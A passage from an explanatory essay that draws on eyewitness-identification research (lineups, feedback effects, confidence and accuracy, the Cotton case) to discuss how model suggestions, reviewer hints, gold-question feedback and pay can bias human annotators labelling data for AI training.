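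An annotator who sees a model's suggestion has no partner to offend, but may still avoid disagreeing if they think the company treats the suggestion as the right answer and will count a correction against them. A company could test for this by promising a randomly chosen half of its annotators that disagreement carries no penalty, and keeping the promise. If that half accepts fewer suggestions than the other half, some of the agreement came from fear of a penalty. The promise would not stop annotators from deferring to the model because they trust its answer over their own, and Baron's results suggest that stressing the importance of the work could increase this deference on difficult items.

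### When the suggestion comes from a machine

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* also tested whether people defer to software when they judge faces. Volunteers compared an unknown criminal's face with three possible matches. They judged a face as more similar when they believed the software had given it a higher similarity score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. None of the three was the criminal, yet 74% of the volunteers identified one of them as the criminal.

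The random scores contained no information, so any influence they had was an error. A real model's suggestions are usually better than chance, which makes their influence harder to judge. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied this influence with 410 paid annotators. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about COVID-19. Five people tagged each quotation with themes such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family.

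One group of annotators saw no suggestions. A second saw a line of text listing GPT-4's tags but wasn't told where the tags came from. A third saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth got a form with GPT-4's tags already highlighted. The table shows the share of GPT-4's tags that annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose the tag | No suggestions | Suggestions shown |
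|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. The 38% figure came from pre-highlighting. Telling annotators that the tags came from AI did little to reduce the tags' influence.

Schroeder and colleagues then treated the majority's tags as the right answers and scored GPT-4 against them, as a company might when it tests a model. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses tags or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's tags were the same in both tests, but it scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its tags as text. The findings about the community also changed. Unaided annotators tagged four quotations as describing a decision based on data, while those who saw the suggestions tagged 19.

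The influenced tags were not necessarily worse, since the task has no agreed right answers and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had missed. But annotators who saw tags from a different model, Llama, moved towards those tags, and Llama's score also rose to 0.79. The two models scored only 0.62 against each other. If the suggestions had only helped people find the right tags, it would be odd for each group to end up so close to the model whose tags it had seen. Annotators who saw suggestions were also more confident, though they did no better on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

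When a task has right answers, researchers can count the errors that annotators miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, some with deliberate errors. Each person checked ten tables. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures, counted towards the results.

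Some participants could just mark the AI's figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct one. The extra work led the second group to make fewer corrections. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the first group. A statistical model that allowed for differences between the participants found no effect on accuracy.

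The first three figures made no difference to how people treated the rest, which suggests that a few early errors won't teach annotators to be careful. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also had no effect. However, people who had expressed more doubt about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate than people who liked AI. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

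The sceptics also had an advantage because most of the seven figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong suggestions and 30% of right ones, while a trusting annotator rejects 55% and 20%. With four wrong suggestions in seven, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the trusting annotator 66%. If nine in ten suggestions are right, the sceptic is still right 70% of the time, but the trusting annotator is right about 78%. A company that recruits sceptics to check a reliable model could therefore get worse labels.

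### Five annotators and one suggestion

Companies often take agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement can overstate the quality of labels when the annotators have all seen the same pre-annotation.

Suppose five annotators answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 70% of the time. All five then see the same suggestion from a model that is also right 70% of the time. Each annotator accepts the suggestion without checking it in 60% of cases and answers as before in the other 40%. When the suggestion is right, an annotator is right with probability 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88. When it is wrong, the probability is 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. Each annotator's overall accuracy is therefore 0.70 × 0.88 + 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.70, the same as before.

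| | No suggestion | One shared suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator is right | 70% | 70% |
| Two annotators agree | 58% | 73% |
| All five agree | 17% | 43% |
| The majority is right | 84% | 73% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 99% | 86% |

The five people agree more often, but their majority verdict becomes less accurate, because a wrong suggestion can mislead all of them at once. The company now pays five people for a verdict only three percentage points more accurate than the model's own.

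If the model is right 90% of the time, the annotators' majority answer is also right 90% of the time. That is better than the 84% they would reach without the model, but they add almost nothing to the model's own accuracy.

Suggestions would distort preference pairs in the same way. Suppose unaided annotators would split evenly between two answers. If a suggestion names one of them, and 60% of annotators accept it while the rest choose as they would have unaided, that answer gets 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80% of the choices. The reward model would learn the same gap in scores as if 80% of annotators had really preferred it.

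### When a suggestion helps

Even so, an annotator may lack information that the model has, or miss something that it finds. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied both situations at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models, and built an AI checker that searched the web and gave its own verdicts. Over 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

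The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the checker's work on sentences that were hard for the checker. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw the checker's search results and the passages it had quoted. This evidence helped when the checker's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A rater can read a quoted passage and still disagree with the checker's verdict about what it proves. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when the checker was right, reaching 86%, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they showed no reliable gain overall. The combined system reached 91.3% when it used the majority judgment of raters who had seen only the evidence.

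The benefit did not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, individuals working unaided were right on 82.7% of all the sentences. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped with the hard ones, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence as well made them less accurate than working alone.

Trained annotators may also resist suggestions better than the crowd workers in the tagging experiment. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025), five annotators labelled Brazilian television news using FrameNet, a database that links words to the kinds of situation they describe. They first labelled sentences from scratch, then corrected a program's labels on sentences they had not yet seen. They kept only 6.6% of the program's labels unchanged and deleted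 about 20%. They also labelled 24% more words and phrases per document than when they worked unaided, and used a wider range of labels. However, the annotators co-wrote the paper, and the program's labels were so incomplete that nobody could easily have accepted them unchanged.

Companies mainly use pre-annotation to save time, but the evidence that it does so is mixed. The FrameNet annotators averaged 13 minutes per sentence with suggestions and 15 without, but were slower with suggestions on seven of the twelve documents. In the tagging experiment, suggestions saved no time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), by contrast, annotators who labelled emotions in texts took about 50% longer without the model's labels, and agreement fell only slightly. That test had two annotators, too few to show that the suggestions had no influence.

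### Recording an answer first

Police can prevent some conformity by separating witnesses and interviewing them quickly. Warning witnesses afterwards is less dependable. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* found that warnings generally reduce the effect of misinformation, but experiments on conversations between witnesses have had mixed results. In one, 28% of people warned a week after the conversation repeated a false detail from their partner, compared with 32% of those not warned. A warning given straight after the conversation did not help significantly either. In another experiment, researchers told people to leave out anything they remembered only from their partner. This sharply reduced how often people repeated their partner's details, but did not eliminate it.

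A witness can also write down what they saw before anyone else influences them. Gabbert and colleagues describe a booklet, the Self-Administered Interview, that guides witnesses through this at the scene. In tests with a staged event, people who used it reported 42% more correct details than people simply asked to say what they had seen. They also resisted false details better later on. Writing down a first answer probably wouldn't strengthen an annotator's memory in the same way, since the item stays on the screen, but it would record what they thought before they saw a suggested answer.

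Forensic scientists have turned this idea into a procedure. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning contributed to the error. Once examiners know what to look for, they can start to see a suspect's features in an unclear print. The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror writes in *Biased and Biasing* that the FBI's laboratory responded partly by putting more emphasis on working in a fixed order.

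Dror and colleagues call their version linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the print from the crime scene, records its features and says how confident they are, and only then sees the suspect's print. They may revise the first analysis within limits that depend on how confident they were. An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for instance, would examine the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's writing.

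According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, it is still unclear how investigators could follow this procedure at a crime scene. The procedure is easier to follow on an annotation form, because the company controls what each screen shows. The annotator would read the item, save a label and a confidence rating, and then see the suggestion. They could change the label, but the company would keep both versions. It could use the first labels to measure agreement or test the model, and the revised ones for training if those proved more accurate on gold questions.

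In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their writers, annotators made their own judgments before they saw the model's labels, and an expert reviewed the disagreements. The model's labels included some cases that people had missed, such as an Italian comment, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", that suggested the writer was vegetarian. The project didn't compare this order with showing the labels first, so we don't know how much bias it prevented. But Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it.

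People sometimes change their first answer after seeing more information. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged how people with a single gunshot wound had died. They tended to follow the background information over the autopsy, regardless of which they saw first, and they changed their autopsy-based conclusions to match the background information. This may sometimes be sensible, because an autopsy reveals little about whether such a shot was suicide, murder or an accident. An annotator may also have good reason to change a label after reading a suggestion, but without the saved first label, nobody can tell that the final one was not independent.

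Answering twice takes longer, so a company might collect unaided labels on only a random tenth of its items. If unaided work takes 50% longer, as it did in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, this would add about 5% to the total time. The company could then compare those labels with the ones annotators gave after seeing suggestions, to see how far the suggestions were moving their answers.

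## Who should not know, or reveal, the expected answer?

A model's suggestion appears on the screen, so the company knows which annotators have seen it. But a person who knows the expected answer can give it away with a smile or a pause, often without realising. To prevent this, psychologists recommend double-blind lineups, in which neither the witness nor the officer showing the photographs knows which person is the suspect. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) cites a 2013 survey of 1,377 US police agencies in which only 31% used double-blind lineups.

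### How an officer gives the answer away

If a witness says that the thief is either the second or the third person, an officer who knows that the second is the suspect may ask what looks familiar about the second. Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, a summary of a 2017 review by the psychologists Margaret Bull Kovera and Andrew Evelo, gives subtler examples. The officer might tell a witness looking at the suspect to take their time, but tell one looking at a filler to be sure to see all the photographs. Both remarks sound like good advice, but they become hints when the officer chooses between them according to where the witness is looking.

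An officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect can influence even people who have no memory of the culprit. *Cognitive Bias in Line-Up Identifications* (Canter, Hammond and Youngs, 2013) used the twelve photographs that police had shown to a key witness in the Lockerbie bombing case. Twelve questioners each asked twenty people to pick out the man convicted of the bombing, and six of the questioners knew which photograph was his. When the questioner didn't know, 10.8% of people chose him, close to the 8.3% expected from guessing, and more than twice as many chose him when the questioner knew. But with only six informed questioners, one or two giving obvious hints could explain much of the difference.

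Experiments with witnesses have given less consistent results. Clark reports in *Balance of Eyewitness Identification Evidence* that early comparisons found no sign that blind lineups protected innocent suspects. He suggests that the students who played the officer may have wanted the witness to pick the suspect but not known how to influence the choice. He and his colleagues therefore trained some of them. If a witness hesitated, the trained officer said "take your time". If a witness mentioned a filler, the officer asked whether they meant that he was the man or only that he looked similar. These prompts raised identifications of innocent suspects from 14% to 36%, and of guilty suspects from 36% to 78%.

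If half of all suspects were guilty, 72% of those identified without the prompts would be guilty, compared with 68% of those identified with them. An identification made with the prompts is therefore slightly weaker evidence, but the prompts produce many more identifications. Clark sees a trade-off in which removing the officer's influence protects innocent people but lets some guilty ones escape. Kovera and Evelo reply that the extra correct identifications come from the officer's suggestion. Their objection seems right, since the police already suspected the person and wanted to know whether the witness independently agreed. Kovera and Evelo also conclude that steering works mainly on witnesses who would otherwise have picked a filler, so it hides errors that would have warned the police that the witness's memory was poor.

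It is still unclear when an officer's knowledge matters most. *Double-blind photoarray administration as a safeguard against investigator bias* reports an experiment with 50 pairs of volunteers, in which this knowledge had an effect only when the officer showed the photographs one at a time with an observer in the room. In *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, Greathouse and Kovera (2008) found the largest effect when witnesses saw all the photographs together after instructions that implied the culprit was among them. In 2016 Steve Charman and Vanessa Quiroz ran an experiment with 312 students, using neutral instructions and showing one photograph at a time. Officers who knew the suspect's identity got more false identifications but not more correct ones. On video, they smiled more often while the witness was looking at the suspect's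 photograph and after the witness chose it.

### What blindness doesn't prevent

An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is can still influence a witness, although the National Institute of Justice's *Police Lineups* states that such an officer cannot do so in any way. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses’ Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021) reports experiments in which witnesses knew that the officer didn't know who the suspect was. The officer, who was working for the researchers, made remarks such as "It seems like you keep coming back to Number 2", and these affected whom the witnesses chose and how confident they were. An officer who doesn't know the suspect can't steer every witness towards that person, but can lead a witness to choose someone they had only glanced at, so the officer also needs to keep quiet.

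An officer can also stop being blind partway through a case, by learning whom an earlier witness picked. In *A Problem with Double-Blind Photospread Procedures*, Douglass, Smith and Fraser-Thill (2005) had 50 people show photographs to an accomplice of the researchers, who picked one and expressed high or low confidence. The same people then showed the photographs to a genuine volunteer, and what they had learned from the accomplice influenced the volunteer's choice. A lineup shown to several witnesses may therefore need several officers.

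Officers who know who the suspect is can also bias the record of what a witness says. According to *Improving Eyewitness-Identification Evidence Through Double-Blind Lineup Administration*, they are more likely to treat a tentative remark as a positive identification if it is about the suspect than if it is about a filler. *Administrator blindness affects the recording of eyewitness lineup outcomes* reports a similar bias in their notes. Independent readers of those notes judged witnesses who had picked the suspect to be more confident than those who had picked a filler. Officers who did not know who the suspect was showed no such bias and took fuller notes.

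### From "I think" to certainty

In July 1984 a man broke into the home of Jennifer Thompson, a college student in North Carolina, and raped her. She studied his face so that she could identify him. Three days later, a detective showed her six photographs. She later recalled looking at them for several minutes and saying of Ronald Cotton's, "I think this is the guy." The detective asked if she was sure, and she said she was. When she asked whether she had done all right, he told her she had done great.

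At a live lineup, Thompson hesitated between two men before choosing Cotton. The police then told her she had picked the same man from the photographs. By the trial in January 1985 she had no doubt, and the jury convicted him. At a second trial, in 1987, she saw the real attacker, Bobby Poole, and did not recognise him. DNA identified Poole in 1995, after Cotton had spent more than ten years in prison.

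Other things besides the officers' praise could have made Thompson more certain. Cotton was the only man in both the photographs and the live lineup, so he would have looked familiar the second time even though he was innocent. Preparing to testify may also have added to her confidence. In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of praise by praising some witnesses and not others.

### When every witness is wrong

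In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed 352 people security footage of a gunman entering a Target store, then asked everyone to pick him out from five photographs. None of the photographs showed him, so every choice was wrong. The experimenter told some of the witnesses, "Good. You identified the actual suspect," and said nothing to others. Soon afterwards, all of them answered the kind of questions a court would ask. Those who had heard the praise remembered being more certain when they chose, having a better view of the gunman, and paying closer attention to his face. They were also more willing to testify (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022, *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*).

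Psychologists call this the post-identification feedback effect. A 2014 meta-analysis by Steblay, Wells and Douglass combined 20 published articles with about 7,000 participants. The National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* gives the effects in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts them into a more familiar comparison, assuming the answers follow a bell curve.

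| Question | Effect of praise (standard deviations) | Share of unpraised witnesses whom the average praised witness exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| How certain were you? | 0.98 | 84% |
| How willing would you be to testify? | 0.98 | 84% |
| How good a basis did you have for your choice? | 0.90 | 82% |
| How easy was it to identify him? | 0.86 | 81% |
| How good was your view? | 0.58 | 72% |
| How closely were you paying attention? | 0.48 | 68% |

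Only 6% of mistaken witnesses who heard no feedback reported confidence of at least 80%, compared with 29% of those who were praised. Praise also made accurate witnesses more confident, but by less, so confidence distinguished them less clearly from mistaken ones. In another experiment, Laura Smalarz and Wells filmed witnesses giving testimony and asked other people whom they believed. People believed 70% of the accurate witnesses and 36% of the mistaken ones when the witnesses had heard no feedback, but about 63% of each group when the witnesses had been praised.

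Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, tested a kind of feedback that is closer to what annotators receive. They showed 1,565 people a staged assault by four men and then four lineups, two with a culprit and two without. After each answer, a message said either that most people had answered the same way or that most had answered differently. The researchers chose the message at random. It affected how often people reported confidence above 70%:

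| Choice | Told most people disagreed | Told most people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the culprit | 39% | 60% |
| Picked someone from a culprit-absent lineup | 13% | 39% |

Because everyone received either encouragement or discouragement, the experiment can't separate their effects. Earlier work suggests that praise matters more. Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, gave 253 mistaken witnesses praise, a correction or no feedback, and only the praise distorted what they remembered.

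### Working out how certain one was

Praise can lead witnesses to report a better view of the culprit than they had an hour earlier. The usual explanation is that people don't remember how certain they felt. When asked, they infer it from whatever information they have, including the news that they were right. They reason that if they picked the right man, they must have been sure and must have seen him well.

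If this explanation is right, feedback should matter most to people who remember least, and Bell and colleagues found evidence that it does. They used a statistical model to estimate which answers came from recognition and which were guesses. High confidence was 72% as common after the discouraging message as after the encouraging one when people recognised the culprit or knew that he was absent, but only 24% as common when they picked someone by guessing. Douglass and Steblay (2006), in *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, found that feedback had smaller effects on answers to more factual questions, such as how long the culprit was in view.

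Other cues also raise witnesses' confidence. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a 1981 experiment in which mistaken witnesses became more confident after a supposed prosecutor told them to prepare for cross-examination. In another experiment, witnesses became more confident when they heard that a second witness had picked the same wrong person. Students who answered the same questions about a classroom incident several times also became more confident, but no more accurate.

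People usually remember the feedback they received but don't realize it influenced them. When Wells and Bradfield asked a further group of witnesses what the experimenter had told them, 90% of those who had received feedback reported it correctly. Between 52% and 90%, depending on the question, denied that it had affected their answers, but it had influenced them just as much as it had the others. A company is therefore unlikely to learn much by asking annotators whether a score has swayed them.

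The feedback effect is clearly an error when people are asked about the past. Raising one's present confidence can be reasonable, because other people's agreement is often some evidence of being right. In Bell and colleagues' experiment the agreement was no evidence, but the participants didn't know that. An annotator who becomes more confident after seeing a high agreement score may likewise be reasoning well. But if a company then counts both the agreement and the confidence as evidence, it counts the agreement twice.

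### A statement before the feedback

The obvious safeguard is to ask witnesses how certain they are right after they choose, before anyone comments. In the National Policing Institute's 2020 survey, 84% of the agencies that showed photographs said they collected such statements, but the survey's summary doesn't include how many did so before giving feedback. Confidence can be informative before anyone influences it, so Thompson's first words about the photograph would have been a better guide than her certainty at trial.

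An early statement can't stop witnesses from changing their account later, but it might help the people who judge their testimony. Smalarz tested this by filming some witnesses as they answered questions about their choice, before they heard any feedback, and later showing the films to some of the people judging their testimony. The films neither protected nor corrected those judgments. However, feedback had not made it harder to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones in this experiment, as it had in the earlier one, so there was little for the films to correct.

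Cross-examination did not help either. Lebensfeld and Smalarz had an interviewer challenge 128 witnesses about feedback they might have heard. Most of those who had been praised admitted that the praise might have influenced at least some of their answers. But the 128 people who judged the testimony were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones when they saw this questioning.

An early rating should help a company more than an early statement helps a court, because the company can use the rating and ignore anything the annotator said later, while a jury has to weigh the statement against a live witness who now sounds certain. This assumes that nothing had already revealed the expected answer when the annotator gave the rating.

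### Hiding names and hypotheses

An annotator who sees that one answer comes from the company's new model knows which answer the company hopes will win. A famous model's name can also create expectations about quality. On Arena, visitors normally see the names only after they vote. In its own comparisons, a company can hide which model wrote each answer by using neutral labels and randomly choosing which model's answer appears on the left. It should also remove answers in which a model names itself or its developer.

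Hiding a model's name may not be enough, because annotators can learn to recognise its style. The company can check by asking annotators, after they have finished, to guess which answer came from the new model. With two models and 100 independent guesses, chance would produce 60 or more correct guesses less than 3% of the time, so a result like that would suggest the comparison wasn't blind.

Annotators also talk to project managers and reviewers, who may know which result the company expects. If the guidelines describe the new model as "less wordy", annotators learn what to look for. A reviewer who asks an annotator to recheck a label has even more influence, especially if the reviewer asks only about unexpected labels. Suppose annotators split evenly between the old and new models' answers. The reviewer sends back every choice of the old model's answer, and 30% of those annotators switch.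 The new model now wins 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 65% of the comparisons. If the reviewer sent back choices of both answers and the same share switched each way, the result would stay at 50%.

The reviewer in this example may never have told anyone what to choose, just as Clark's trained officers never named the suspect. A company can avoid the problem by picking labels for review at random, or by sending both answers to someone who doesn't know which model is new. That person should also decide how to record a comment such as "B, maybe".

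### Scores and pay

Gold questions let a company check annotators without revealing the expected answers, but some companies also show annotators their scores. A "correct" message works like the officer's praise, and an agreement score is almost the same as Bell and colleagues' message about what most people answered. If annotators see either before they rate their confidence, their ratings will partly reflect the feedback. The witness results suggest that the distortion will probably be greatest when annotators were guessing.

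Feedback can do more damage in annotation than in a lineup because the annotator has more items to judge. Hearing "good" may change how a witness remembers one choice, but an annotator who hears it after each gold question can learn the preferences of whoever wrote the gold answers and apply them to thousands of other items. This is useful if the gold answers are right, but if their author merely prefers long answers, all the annotators can learn that bias.

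Pay can have this effect even on people who haven't changed their minds. Suppose an annotator thinks answer A is better, but believes there is a 60% chance that the reference label is B. If matching the label earns 10 cents, choosing B is worth 6 cents on average and choosing A is worth 4. The annotator chooses B, and the company records a preference that the annotator doesn't have. People don't always respond to such incentives, and the bonus for accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment with greenhouse gas figures had no effect. They may respond more to the threat of losing the work.

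Removing annotators who disagree with the gold answers also changes the data, even if no annotator changes their judgments. Suppose half the annotators prefer the shorter of two answers and half the longer, and the gold questions favour long answers. If the company drops half of those who prefer short answers, the share of annotators who prefer the longer answer rises from 50% to 67% (0.50/0.75). The remaining annotators agree with each other more, which looks like better quality.

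This may be reasonable under Coyne's extension model. But if a company wants to know what the public prefers, it has replaced part of the public's answer with its own. It can still remove people who click at random by using gold questions that almost everyone who reads them answers the same way.

The evidence for these rules comes from experiments with witnesses, so the size of the effects on annotators is uncertain. A company could measure the effects by showing model names or scores to a random half of its annotators.

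### Practice items and live items

One objection is that annotators need feedback to learn. A new annotator who misunderstands the guidelines will keep making the same mistake if nobody points it out. In the grid game described earlier, people who were taught how to score a path changed their choices. A witness doesn't need this help, since the police want a report of one event, not a skill.

Companies can meet this need by separating annotator training from live labelling. During training, annotators work on practice items whose labels never enter the data. After each item, they see the reference answer and the reasons for it, and can argue if they think it is wrong. If they were told only "incorrect", they would just learn to guess what the company wants. Once live labelling begins, the company stops telling annotators whether individual answers matched the reference, and collects each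 label and confidence rating before showing them anything else.

If hidden gold questions later show that many annotators have misread a rule, the company can pause the work, explain the rule with new practice items and start a new batch. It should not correct annotators one label at a time. It should keep the earlier labels separate and have annotators redo a sample of those items to see how much the retraining changed their answers. An individual who is doing badly can go through the same practice before the company decides whether to remove them.

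The practice items also have to suit the task. When annotators check facts, a reference answer can show them what they missed. When the company wants the annotators' own preferences, practice can teach them how to use the form and what the scale means, but nobody should mark a preference as wrong.

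## When does a witness's confidence predict accuracy?

Confidence ratings are worth collecting only if confident answers are more often right. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether this is true of witnesses. Many used to tell courts that a sure witness was hardly more reliable than a hesitant one, but now think that a witness who is sure at the first lineup is usually right, as long as the police ran the lineup properly. Psychologists still disagree about witnesses who had a poor view.

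### Why courts came to distrust confidence

Early researchers calculated the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which is 0 when confidence doesn't help predict who is right and 1 when it predicts perfectly. In the first experiments it was usually between 0 and 0.20. Judges noticed these results, and in 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial courts to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty. New Jersey's 2012 jury instructions called confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". The Georgia ruling did not distinguish between a witness's confidence at the lineup and at the trial, by which time police praise may have inflated it.

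The early correlations between confidence and accuracy also mixed witnesses who had picked someone with those who had picked nobody. In 1995 Sporer and colleagues reanalysed 30 experiments and looked separately at those who had picked someone, since only they would testify against that person. For these witnesses the correlation rose to 0.41, a medium to large effect by the usual standards, but other researchers kept citing the paper as evidence that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

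Wixted and Wells (2017) argued in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that even a correlation of 0.41 understates how well confidence predicts accuracy. They obtained the original data from three of Sporer's 30 experiments, where the correlation averaged 0.37. Yet witnesses who picked the suspect were right 61% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 97% at the highest. In 15 experiments that used a scale from 0 to 100, the figures were 64% for ratings of 0–20 and 97% for ratings of 90–100. Accuracy at the top of the scale was at least 94% in all 15.

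Wixted and Wells limit their claim that confidence predicts accuracy to a witness's first test under what they call pristine conditions. The lineup contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the fillers, people known to be innocent. The police warn the witness that the culprit may be absent, the officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is, and the witness immediately says how confident they are. Jennifer Thompson's first lineup didn't meet the first condition because all the photographs showed suspects, so the police could not have recognised any choice she made as a mistake.

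Low confidence is a warning that the witness may be wrong, however the police ran the lineup. In most of the DNA exonerations that involved a mistaken witness, the witness was unsure at first and sounded certain only by the trial. If the courts had looked at the first statement instead of ignoring confidence altogether, they might have acquitted some of the defendants.

### How a low correlation can hide accurate witnesses

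The correlation between confidence and accuracy depends partly on how many witnesses report each level of confidence. This is true even if the witnesses are perfectly calibrated, so that 60% of those who say they are 60% sure are right, and so on for every other level.

| Stated confidence | Witnesses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 |
| 60% | 400 | 240 |
| 80% | 400 | 320 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

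These witnesses use the scale perfectly, yet the correlation is only 0.35 because most of them are in the two middle groups, which differ little in confidence and each contain many right and many wrong answers. But a juror only needs to know how often witnesses as confident as the one in court are right. In this example, witnesses who said "100%" at the lineup are always right. Juslin and colleagues pointed this out in 1996 and proposed plotting accuracy at each level of confidence instead.

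These plots, called calibration curves, showed a strong relationship but still made the surest witnesses look overconfident. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, witnesses who were 0–20% sure were right 27% of the time, and those who were 90–100% sure were right 85% of the time. However, the curves count every choice of a filler as an error, although a witness who picks a filler never testifies against that person. Wixted and Wells therefore left fillers out, using a method that Laura Mickes had introduced in 2015 as confidence–accuracy characteristic analysis. At each level of confidence,

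accuracy = guilty suspects chosen / (guilty suspects chosen + innocent suspects chosen)

This removes most of the errors. Someone who picks at random from a fair lineup of six will choose a filler five times out of six. The 97% therefore depends on the lineup's design as well as the witness's memory.

### Two curves and three thresholds

Signal detection theory explains why confidence and accuracy should go together. Every face matches a witness's memory of the culprit to some degree. The culprit's own face usually matches best, but an innocent person may happen to look familiar, and the culprit may look different in a photograph. Over many witnesses, the strengths of these matches form two overlapping bell curves, one for innocent suspects and one for guilty suspects. The distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (discriminability). When d′ is 0, the curves coincide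 and witnesses can't tell the guilty from the innocent.

A witness picks someone only if the match exceeds their response criterion, and they have higher criteria for medium and high confidence. Suppose d′ is 2, so that the match averages 0 for innocent suspects and 2 for guilty ones, and the three criteria are 1, 1.5 and 2.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the police show each witness one suspect instead of a lineup, and that half of the suspects are guilty.

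| Strength of match | Confidence | Share of guilty suspects | Share of innocent suspects | Choices that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | Low | 15% | 9% | 62% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | Medium | 38% | 6% | 86% |
| Above 2.5 | High | 31% | 0.6% | 98% |

The theory assumes that witnesses at a lineup find the face that best matches their memory and compare the strength of that match with their criteria. The most confident witnesses are nearly always right because innocent faces very rarely match that strongly.

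### 348 lineups in Houston

The theory also gives researchers a way to study real cases, in which nobody knows for certain who is guilty. In 2013 the Robbery Division of the Houston Police Department took part in a study of 348 photo lineups, each with one suspect and five fillers. The suspects were strangers to the witnesses, and the investigators did not know which photograph showed the suspect. As soon as witnesses picked someone, they called the choice "weak tentative", "strong tentative" or "positive". To check that the lineups were fair, the researchers gave about 50 people the witnesses' descriptions and asked them to find the suspect in a random sample of 30 lineups. They picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the one in six expected by chance.

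In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect should attract no more choices than any one of the fillers. The Houston witnesses chose a suspect with high confidence 72 times and a filler with high confidence 17 times. Seventeen choices spread over five fillers is about three each, so Wixted and Wells estimated that about three of the 72 suspects were innocent and the other 69, or 96%, were guilty. If anything, this overstates the number of innocent suspects, because some of the 17 filler choices came from lineups in which the suspect was guilty.

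Fitting the full signal detection model gave an accuracy of about 97% at high confidence and about 50% at low confidence. The model also estimated that only 35% of the lineups contained a guilty suspect. It can estimate this share because lineups with and without the culprit produce different patterns of choices. When the culprit is absent, choices are spread over all six photographs, mostly with low confidence, but when the culprit is present, confident choices are concentrated on the suspect. The model finds the mix of the two kinds of lineup that best fits the actual counts.

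Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, tested this method on laboratory lineups for which the truth was known. They pooled the lineups with and without a culprit, as if they didn't know which were which, and used the model to estimate the share that contained the culprit. The estimates were close to the true shares, at 45% compared with 50% in one set and 60% compared with 61% in another.

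All of these estimates assume that innocent suspects didn't stand out. Several researchers doubt this, including Gary Wells, who co-wrote the 2017 review. A witness might have seen the suspect's photograph on social media, or the police might have picked the suspect because he resembled a published picture. Wixted and Mickes responded by fitting a version of the model in which innocent suspects could look more familiar than fillers. In the best fit, innocent suspects looked no more familiar, and the 35% didn't change. The same version had detected bias in simulated data, but the simulations used up to 200,000 decisions, so it could have missed a modest bias in 348 real lineups.

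### 6,230 people in a laboratory study

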